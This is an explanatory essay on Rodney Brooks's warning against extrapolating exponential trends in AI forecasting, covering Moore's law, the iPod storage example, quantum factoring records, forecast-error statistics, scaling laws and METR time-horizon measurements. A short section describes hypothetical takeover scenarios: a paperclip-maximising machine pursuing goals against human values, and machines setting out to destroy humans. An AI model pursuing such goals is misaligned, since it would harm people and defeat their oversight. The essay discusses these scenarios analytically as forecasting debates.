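# Rodney Brooks's Warning Against Extrapolating Exponentials in AI Predictions

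## What is the "exponentials" error, and what are the other six?

People make the "exponentials" error when they assume that a quantity will keep doubling because it has doubled at regular intervals so far, or that artificial intelligence must improve exponentially because computers have. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls this habit "exponentialism" and lists it fifth among seven errors behind bad predictions about AI.

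Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT. According to his MIT biography, he ran the university's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its successor, CSAIL, from 1997 to 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His list of seven errors comes from *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay he published on his blog on 7 September 2017. He had been annoyed by a news story predicting that robots would take half of existing jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that the number of groundskeepers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks wrote that no robots were doing that work at the time. He published a shorter version in MIT Technology Review on 6 October 2017, which still lists seven errors but reduces a long opening survey of the predictions he was attacking to one sentence.

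### Exponential growth, doubling times and S-curves

People often say "exponential" when they mean "fast". In *The End of Moore's Law*, a February 2017 blog post, Brooks says this makes him cranky and gives the strict meaning. Growth is exponential only if the quantity rises by the same ratio over any two periods of equal length. A quantity that doubles every year meets this definition, but one that grows by a thousand every year doesn't, however large it gets. The time a quantity takes to double is called its doubling time, which is about two years for growth of 41% a year.

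Plenty of growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply, then levels off near some limit. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year forever. Another starts the same way but can never pass 1,000. It follows the standard S-curve formula, which gives 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−t) after t years.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
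| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

At year 5 a small measurement error would hide the difference, but at year 15 the exponential is more than thirty times higher. So a forecaster at year 5 can't determine the limit by fitting a curve to the data, however carefully, and has to learn about it from another source, such as physics or a count of possible customers.

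### Moore's law

The exponential most people have in mind is Moore's law. In April 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per circuit at which each component costs least, a narrower measure than most later versions of the law use. Adding components to a circuit lowers the cost of each component until too many circuits come out defective. In 1965 the lowest cost came at about 50 components. Moore wrote that this number had been roughly doubling every year, saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

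Moore based his forecast on very little data. Brooks finds four real points on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965. A fifth point, for 1959, represents a single component from before anyone had made an integrated circuit, and Brooks calls it null. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, includes that point and counts five. Ten more doublings from 64 give Moore's forecast of 65,536.

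The forecast held up. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analyzed what had caused the growth. Components per chip had multiplied about 65,000-fold since 1959. Bigger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, together 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could add perhaps only another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

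Brooks says Moore's Law lasted about fifty years, with a doubling time that grew from one year to a little over two. His figures support this. The smallest feature on Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, measured 10 micrometres, and in early 2017 Brooks was expecting the first mass-market chips with features of 10 nanometres. If features shrank a thousandfold in each direction, density doubled about twenty times in 46 years, or once every 2.3 years. By Brooks's strict definition, the fifty years were not a single exponential, because the yearly growth ratio fell over that time.

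The industry itself created some of the regularity. The Computer History Museum calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brooks explains that chipmakers knew when the market would expect the next size of memory chip and hurried to have it ready, while computer designers planned machines around parts that did not exist yet.

Feldman (2017) reported that the traditional cycle of 18 months to two years was over, and that Intel seemed to be planning a fourth generation of processors on essentially the manufacturing process it had introduced in 2014. Brooks also declared Moore's law dead in its classical sense. But the investor Steve Jurvetson had posted an updated version of a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, on which calculations per second per dollar kept climbing. Brooks grants the growth but notes that the last points on the chart are graphics processors, which are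 superb at some computations and poor at others, and he calls the switch "a bit of a sleight of hand". He is right that this isn't what Moore counted, but someone who wants to know how much computing a dollar buys for training AI could fairly answer that they never cared about Moore's quantity.

In the 2017 essay, Brooks argues that fifty years of Moore's law, which made Silicon Valley rich, persuaded too many people that everything in technology, AI included, grows the same way. He had once been less worried about this himself. In a 2004 column, *The Other Exponentials*, he projected the storage of the iPod music player twenty years ahead and said of such trends, "Bring them on!" By 2017 he was warning that a real exponential can hit a physical limit or run out of willing buyers, and that AI progress may never have been exponential. He considered the success of deep learning an isolated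 event. In January 2025, in a sentence that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he described the error as claiming without warrant that some other process will follow "a Moore's-like law".

### The four kinds of prediction

Brooks sorts the predictions he objects to into four kinds, lettered A to D.

Item A is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning machines that act on their own in the world much as living beings do. Brooks went into the field because of this idea. He thinks AGI is possible in principle but much further away than the pundits believe.

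B is the Singularity, in which a machine becomes better at AI research than people are and builds a better machine, which then builds a better one still. Ever faster computers speed up each round, and beyond some point nobody can predict what happens.

C is misaligned values, where machines become superhumanly good at getting things done without sharing human values. The usual example is a machine told to make paper clips that turns everything within reach into paper clips. Brooks replies that a program clever enough to outwit human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. His reply seems to miss the case that worries the people he is answering, since a machine could understand the trouble and still have no goal that made it stop.

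In case D, machines come to dislike humans and set out to destroy them, as in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Brooks calls this "even wronger than case C".

Brooks labels each of the seven errors with the letters of the predictions it damages most. The label for exponentials is "A,B,B,B,…", a joking way to show that the error mainly affects B, the Singularity. That prediction requires sustained growth in both computing power and machines' ability to improve themselves, and Brooks says it includes the idea of "an unending Moore's law". If either kind of growth turns out to follow an S-curve, the takeoff may stall well before machines become unimaginably capable.

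He also denies that computing power is enough even to get started. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He added that biologists had known the full wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, yet the project to simulate the worm was not even half finished. His remark about code was soon out of date. In 2025 Brooks, in *AI: great expectations*, named writing programs as one of the more consistently successful uses of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots.

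Brooks writes that followers of "one particular Singularity prophet" believe the Singularity will happen in 2029, "as it has been written". He treats the belief as a religion that promises eternal life to those who upload their minds in time. He doesn't name the prophet. If he means Kurzweil, whom the description otherwise fits, he has the date wrong, because Kurzweil predicts human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

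### The other six errors

Of the other six errors, **imagining magic** is the most similar to exponentialism, because projecting an exponential with no ceiling makes much the same claim about a technology without known limits. Brooks starts from Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He then imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward in time to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches it play films and church music and display his own annotated *Principia*. Because he doesn't know how it works, he can't tell what its limits are. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and he might well ask whether it turns lead into gold. Brooks hears people talk about future AI in the same way, and complains that nobody can refute a claim about a thing with no known limits.

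**Performance versus competence** is the error of assuming that a machine that does one task well also has the related abilities a person would have. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could write the caption but couldn't answer those questions. Current chatbots that accept images answer them easily, so the example is dated, but a machine's success at one task is still a poor guide to which related tasks it will fail.

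**Suitcase words**, a term Brooks takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, are words with many meanings. "Learning" can mean picking up a tune, using chopsticks or finding one's way around a city, and people who hear that a machine "learns" assume it can learn in all these ways. Brooks lists 22 verbs that researchers had applied to machines in a narrow sense, including "understand", "reason" and "imagine".

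Both of these errors matter for exponentials because a growth curve has to plot some measured quantity. For AI, that is usually a score on some set of tasks. Even if the score doubles every year, it doesn't follow that "intelligence" is doubling. That conclusion mistakes narrow performance for broad competence, which is easy to do because the word "intelligence" covers so many abilities.

The **speed of deployment** would hold AI back even if the exponentials were real. Brooks's favourite evidence is the programmable logic controller, which runs most factory machinery. Manufacturers introduced it in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays, and technicians still program it as if it were a cabinet of 24-volt relays. One big maker told him that it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. On the day he was writing, Tesla was advertising for controller technicians at its car factory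 in Fremont. Nine years later, Brooks made the same point in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), which says that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software typically takes twenty or more to spread widely, and any technology takes over fifty to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether generative AI might be compressing these cycles, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake". He may be right, but he is also extrapolating from the slowness of earlier technologies to the slowness of this one.

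The first error on the list, **over- and underestimating**, is in tension with the fifth, exponentials. It rests on Amara's law, futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme repeatedly, and did not generally accept it until the early 2000s. Today GPS helps synchronise the power grid and determine which seed farmers plant where. One commenter on the essay fairly pointed out that exponential growth looks the same to someone expecting a straight line, slow at first and then far beyond expectation. Brooks himself says that people are probably underestimating AI in the long term, so his disagreement is about how long that term is.

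**Hollywood scenarios** have the least to do with exponentials, and Brooks marks them C and D only. Screenwriters change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner*, the detective calls a nearly human android from a pay phone. Brooks expects that before any dangerous machine arrives, people will have had long practice with lesser ones, first the merely annoying and then the "really grumpy".

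Brooks has since changed which errors he blames for what. In his January 2025 review of his predictions, he picked out four as most relevant: performance versus competence, magic, exponentialism and speed of deployment. Wladawsky-Berger presents all four as causes of the excitement over both LLMs and robots. By May that year, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks attributed enthusiasm for generative AI mainly to magic and to mistaking performance for competence. He linked exponentialism and speed of deployment to humanoid robots, whose promoters argue that robots will get cheaper the way computing did. Brooks replies that engineers could halve the current in a circuit about 22 times, a factor of four million, because a circuit only has to detect whether a current is flowing. Robots can't be scaled down that far because they have to lift things. He allows that today's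 robots may be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to a quarter.

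## Why do exponential trends stop, and do Brooks's examples show it?

Brooks writes that an exponential trend can stop because it reaches a physical limit or because customers stop wanting more. It may also never have been exponential. He attributes the end of Moore's law to a physical limit. His example of saturated demand is Facebook, whose growth must eventually level off because it will run out of people to sign up. AI is his example of a process that was never exponential.

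Brooks's explanation of why Moore's law lasted so long is probably the strongest part of his argument. A circuit only has to detect whether a signal is there, a point he later used in arguing against cheap humanoid robots. Engineers can therefore keep halving the number of electrons without changing the result, until so few remain that quantum effects dominate. Brooks thought silicon had reached that point by 2017. Twenty halvings reduce a million electrons to about one, so someone who knew the starting charge could have estimated how many halvings were left without looking at the growth curve. Few products can be halved this way; a car with half the fuel, for example, goes only half as far.

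This explains why chips could keep shrinking, but not why each step took two years rather than five. That pace came from money and from the industry's habit of planning around a two-year schedule. Heat became a limit long before the number of electrons did. Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz because chips couldn't get rid of the heat, while the number of components kept doubling. So even on a single chip, different quantities reach their physical limits at different times.

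### The iPod

Brooks's main example of saturated demand is the iPod. When he ran CSAIL, he used to show sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. That storage had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes (GB) in 2003 to 160 GB in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 GB by 2017. When he wrote the essay that year, the top iPhone had 256 GB and cost more than $400, and the top iPod had 128 GB.

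Brooks jokes that Gregor Mendel would have been proud of such perfect data. Mendel's published pea counts are known for matching his theory a little too closely. The comparison fits better than Brooks may have intended, because his table doesn't match Apple's real prices.

| Year | Brooks's figure (GB) | Apple's hard-drive iPod nearest $400 at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 | 20 GB, $399 |
| 2004 | 20 | 40 GB, $399 |
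| 2005 | 40 | 60 GB, $399 |
| 2006 | 80 | 80 GB, $349 |
| 2007 | 160 | 160 GB, $349 |

From 2003 to 2006 the real figures rise linearly, by 20 GB a year. The 2006 price cut makes the growth per dollar somewhat steeper, but by Brooks's own strict definition, his example of a collapsed exponential was barely exponential. Over the whole four years storage grew eightfold. Extrapolating from that gives about 29,000 GB for 2017, still more than a hundred times too high.

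Apple's 2007 range suggests that Brooks was at least partly right that limited demand stopped the growth in iPod storage. In the same week that Apple introduced the 160 GB iPod at $349, it introduced the iPod touch, which used flash memory instead of a hard drive. The 16 GB touch cost $399, and plenty of people paid more for a tenth of the storage because they wanted the touchscreen and wireless connection. Apple didn't sell an iPod with more than 160 GB until 2019, when it offered a 256 GB touch.

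But storage prices also began to fall more slowly. Hitachi's first one-terabyte (1,000 GB) desktop drive cost $399 in 2007, and ten years later the same money bought roughly 10 terabytes, a doubling about every three years. Nobody could have bought 160 terabytes of storage for $400 in 2017, even in a device too big for a pocket. Demand ended the iPod trend first, but supply would have ended it not much later.

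A forecaster can also know that demand will saturate without knowing when. In his 2004 MIT Technology Review column, Brooks observed that a 20 GB iPod could already hold the average listener's entire music collection. He expected collections to grow, and for a while Apple kept selling bigger iPods. The top model's capacity grew another eightfold after reaching the size that, by his account, was enough for most customers.

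### Two forecasts from 2004

In that column, Brooks made this kind of extrapolation in earnest. He projected from two data points, 10 GB in 2003 and 20 GB in 2004, that people would carry 20 million GB in their pockets in twenty years. His arithmetic was right, since twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million. But the largest iPhone held 1,000 GB in 2024, so his forecast was about 20,000 times too high.

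Brooks imagined a teenager of the 2020s carrying every film ever made on a $400 iPod. Teenagers did get something like this, but through streaming. The same column forecast that wireless connections would become 20 times faster within five years and that people would live "always-connected broadband lives". He listed storage and bandwidth as two separate exponentials and didn't consider that growth in one might remove the need for the other.

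Brooks's forecast for the cost of DNA sequencing missed in the opposite direction. Sequencing a genome means reading its base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, and a human genome has about 3.2 billion of them. Reading one base pair cost $10 in 1990, and Brooks expected the cost to fall a thousandfold, to one cent, by 2005. Another thousandfold fall by 2020 would bring the cost of a whole genome down to $32,000.

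According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which publishes the costs at the sequencing centres it funds, a genome cost less than $32,000 by 2010 and about $700 by 2020. Brooks's figure was about 45 times too high, so he greatly underestimated the progress. The cost fell so quickly because the centres switched around 2008 to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

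In one short column, Brooks extrapolated exponentials from two points and was far too optimistic about iPod storage and much too pessimistic about genome sequencing. A warning about exponentialism in 2004 would have improved his iPod forecast but made his genome forecast even worse.

### Factoring with quantum computers

More than twenty years later, Brooks extrapolated from two points again, this time to show how slow progress would be. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the prime factors of a very large number. The numbers it uses have at least 1,024 binary digits, or bits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would find the factors quickly on a quantum computer, if anyone could build one large and reliable enough.

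In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that quantum computers had factored a 4-bit number, 15, by 2001 and 35-bit numbers by late 2024. He counts 31 doublings in 23 years, calls this "quite exponential", and adds that at the same rate, reaching the smallest RSA numbers could take "another 500 years".

It would take longer than that by his own figures. A gain of 31 bits in 23 years is 1.35 bits a year, and at that rate the remaining 989 bits would take about 730 years.

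His example also shows that whether progress looks exponential depends on what is measured. Each extra bit doubles the size of the numbers a computer can handle, so the same record is a straight line rising by 1.35 a year when plotted in bits, and an exponential doubling every nine months when plotted as the largest number factored. Bits are the more sensible measure here, because the work Shor's algorithm has to do depends on the number of bits.

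Brooks's figure of 35 bits seems to be a misreading. His description of a simulated quantum computer factoring a 39-bit number matches, digit for digit, a result in *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues, 2024). That paper reports that Shor's algorithm on real digital quantum computers has factored only integers up to 35, a number with six bits. Going from four bits to six in 23 years puts 1,024 bits nearly 12,000 years away. The correction strengthens Brooks's point that progress has been slow, but it also makes the extrapolation look even less plausible.

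*Extrapolating quantum factoring* (Cook, 2025) does the same exercise as a deliberate absurdity, using the numbers factored by quantum computers, 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012. These two points fit three growth assumptions equally well, but each assumption gives a very different forecast for RSA encryption. If the size of the number factored grows linearly, RSA will outlast the universe. If the number of bits grows linearly, RSA will be broken in 20,000 years. If the number of bits doubles every decade, a rate Cook admits is arbitrary, RSA will be broken in about 100 years.

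Even a much longer list of factoring records might not help with extrapolation. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, compares the circuits for factoring 15 and 21 and finds that the one for 21 needs 115 times as many entangling gates, the demanding operations that link two quantum bits (qubits). Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is a series of multiplications. For 15, six of the eight are multiplications by one, which the machine can skip, another takes almost no work, and the last only requires swapping a few bits, because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21, none are multiplications by one, and nearly all must be carried out in full.

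Gidney doesn't accept the published factorings of 21, because the experimenters simplified their circuits in ways that required knowing the answer. He recommends tracking progress in error correction instead, since qubits make far too many mistakes for a long calculation. The factoring record could stay flat for years while engineers solve that problem, then rise quickly.

Meanwhile, the estimated number of qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit key has fallen. The standard estimate in 2021 was 20 million error-prone qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cuts that at least twentyfold, and a list of the largest numbers factored doesn't show any of this progress. Brooks also has a better argument than the 500-year figure. He doubts that anyone can invent new error-correction methods, test them and put them into production within a decade, which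 people can check against what engineers are doing.

### How far can a trend be trusted?

These are a handful of cases, and Brooks picked most of them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation much more systematically, on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, hard drives, solar panels, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts. For each one, they calculated the average yearly change over the six years of data up to some past year, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the projection with the actual cost.

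In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year as well. This leads to a formula for the expected squared error of a forecast:

E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

E is the error in the natural logarithm of the cost, K is the typical size of one year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record, one fewer than the number of annual data points. The term τ comes from future shocks, which more data can't remove. The term τ²/m comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which is multiplied by the number of years ahead, so this term grows quickly with the horizon and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the extra error from estimating K from the same few points.

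The table applies this to a ten-year forecast. The last column assumes that the forecaster already knows K from a similar technology, which removes the penalty. It uses Farmer and Lafond's value for hard drives, 0.32.

| Annual data points | Typical error, in yearly shocks | Typical miss for storage, if K is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | formula doesn't apply | 29-fold |
| 5 | 10.2 | 7-fold |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3-fold |

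Two points give only one yearly change, so the forecaster can estimate a trend but not how much it varies from year to year, and the formula requires m to be greater than 3. Five points are barely enough to use it. Fifty points bring the error close to 3.2 shocks, the minimum that would remain if the trend were known perfectly. The fifty-point row applies the formula to a longer record than most of Farmer and Lafond's, few of which exceeded 35 years. It also assumes that the underlying rate never changes, which wasn't true of Moore's law.

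The formula doesn't give a usable error estimate for Brooks's iPod table. Every figure is exactly double the one before, so the estimated shock is zero, and so is the expected error at any distance ahead. A perfect fit is a reason to worry about the data. With the hard-drive value for K, a forecast from five points should typically miss by a factor of 7 after ten years, but this one missed by a factor of 640. Ordinary noise is a poor explanation for a miss that large and, as Brooks says, something had changed.

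The misses in the 2004 column are less remarkable. A twenty-year storage forecast based on two points a year apart should typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 700. Brooks's was off by a factor of 20,000, which is one and a half times the typical error on a logarithmic scale. His sequencing forecast had a better basis than it seems, because the estimated trend depends only on the first and last points, and his were 15 years apart. But sequencing costs are extremely erratic (K is 0.83), partly because they dropped suddenly after 2007. The typical error over another 15 years would be a factor of about 90, and his was 45. Brooks's mistake in 2004 was more in giving single numbers, when a realistic range would have covered several orders of magnitude, than in using exponentials.

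In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. They adjusted the model for this. They found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, which is weak evidence for Brooks's argument.

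Their results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working partway through the record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. They also studied costs, and they mention that the quantity people produce seems more likely to stray from an exponential. The storage in an iPod is closer to a quantity than a cost, since Apple chose it based on what customers wanted.

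A different kind of trend line wouldn't have helped much. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units ever made instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up using similar data, found that forecasts from Wright's law usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on dates, and by a similar amount.

### When one technology replaces another

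Brooks's three reasons apply to one technology at a time, and computing speed has kept growing because the industry has repeatedly switched technologies. When clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, chipmakers put several processors on each chip, and programmers split large jobs among them. The fastest supercomputers became about a trillion times faster between 1965 and 2015, doubling in speed every 15 months, although several of the technologies inside them hit limits. Kurzweil's chart of computing speed covers five families of machine since 1900. Each family follows its own S-curve, and companies try to move to the next one as the old one flattens, so overall computing speed can keep growing exponentially even if no single family does.

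There is an economic reason to expect further progress in chips. The cost of a factory for the newest chips roughly doubles every four years, so manufacturers need an ever larger market to pay for it, and that larger market also pays for research into the next technology. But if customers stop buying, as they did with large iPods, manufacturers lose the money for that research.

The replacement also has to improve the quantity being tracked. Parallel sequencing machines sharply reduced the cost of sequencing a genome. Flash memory was smaller and sturdier than the iPod's hard drive but cost much more per gigabyte, so Apple's switch to it set the storage trend back by years. A forecaster who expects a trend to outlast its current technology is therefore also predicting a suitable successor, and should be able to say what it might be.

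## What do forecasters who extrapolate AI trends reply?

Brooks thinks AI is an example of the last of the three ways an exponential can fail, in which the trend was never exponential in the first place. In 2017 he called deep learning's success "an isolated event", because it had taken thirty years of work and nobody saw it coming. He expected more such events, in which a neglected branch of research suddenly improves AI across many applications. But no "law" governs how often they will happen, because no physical process drives AI research the way repeated halving drove Moore's law.

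LLMs didn't change Brooks's mind. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, from March 2023, he listed about 25 earlier AI technologies that had each persuaded people that human-level intelligence was near, and put LLMs at the end of the list. He wrote that GPT models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would never produce anything original by themselves, "no matter how big", and that this would take "some other sort of engine" attached to them. He also asked himself whether, having rightly discounted every earlier wave of hype, he was now just pattern matching. It's a fair question, since expecting LLMs to fall short because the earlier technologies did is also extrapolation.

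Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends rarely answer Brooks by name. They mostly answer the general claim that AI progress has no regular driver. The closest thing to a direct exchange came in March 2019, when Brooks replied to an essay that hadn't mentioned him.

### The bitter lesson

The essay was by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that researchers keep building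 in knowledge because it does help at first. Computing power hardly changes during a single project, but it grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

If Sutton is right, deep learning's success was one instance of a pattern driven by the exponentially falling cost of computation. But his essay doesn't supply the timetable that Brooks says is missing. For example, he doesn't explain why Go took twenty years longer than chess, rather than ten or forty.

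Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that AI systems still relied on human knowledge. Image-labelling networks work because their designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They had not built in people's ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, and one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

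He also saw problems with the supply of computation. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019, a situation he called unsustainable. Some computer architects were telling him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. Chips built for AI would help, but he expected each to work with only one network structure, so every new problem would need new hardware.

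Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for universities, but he underestimated how much companies would pay. They bought far more chips, including specialised ones, and computing power for AI kept growing quickly. Sutton's account also needs amending. He credited falling costs, but much of the growth since then has come from rising budgets, which have different limits from chips.

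### Computing power and scaling laws

The forecasters' main reply to Brooks is that they can measure what drives AI progress. In January 2020, less than three years after he denied there was any law, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error, meaning how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as training compute rises:

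error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, and some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

To get a date from the formula, a forecaster also needs to know how fast training compute is growing. It doubles every five months for notable models, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). At that pace, twenty doublings would take a little over eight years. The formula also doesn't predict what a model with half the error could do. Forecasters have measured how much computation money buys and how computation reduces error, but they have no comparable law relating error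 to useful ability, so Brooks's objection still applies to that step.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed figures on the supply of computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Josh You adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates the total available. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measures the capacity to run AI agents, which has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch also tracks Anthropic's spending on computing power in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

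| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips' computing power, 2023 | about 6× | 5 months |
| New AI chips' computing power, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 8 months |

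The first two rows partly support both sides. Anyone who had extrapolated the 2023 rate would have been about nine times too high after two and a half years, which is the mistake Brooks warns about. By his strict definition, growth that slows from 6× to 2.5× a year isn't a single exponential. But doubling every nine months is still much faster than Moore's law ever was over a long period. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

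Demand for AI also doesn't look saturated, whereas demand for iPods with more storage was. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for the text AI models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure ability directly comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a minute and fail on those that take days. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours.

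| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. At the historical rate, a horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025 would have grown to a little over two and a half hours a year later. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower bound is about twice what the historical rate implied.

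A 50% success rate is a low standard for work anyone depends on. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. People also read far too much into the METR chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often they post it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office workforce, even though the chart mostly measures performance on software tasks.

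A more basic doubt is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Some of the early exponential growth may come from the choice of units, as with the quantum factoring record. But the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the choice of units can't explain why horizons have grown faster since.

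The human times are uncertain too, because METR sometimes had only a few successful attempts to average, and for some tasks none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time would change if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

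By early 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the idea of a time horizon breaks down for much longer tasks. Most year-long software projects are collections of shorter ones. If a model could reliably do two weeks of work and keep good notes, it might be able to keep working almost indefinitely, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability.

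METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Brooks would call this performance without competence, and it limits what anyone can infer from the rest of METR's time horizon chart.

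### How the extrapolations have done

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes to people who dismissed Covid in early 2020 because there were few cases. Extending METR's trend, he predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026 on METR's central estimate, if a 50% success rate is enough. But his analogy also supports Brooks, because an epidemic is a standard example of an S-curve, slowing as it runs out of people to infect.

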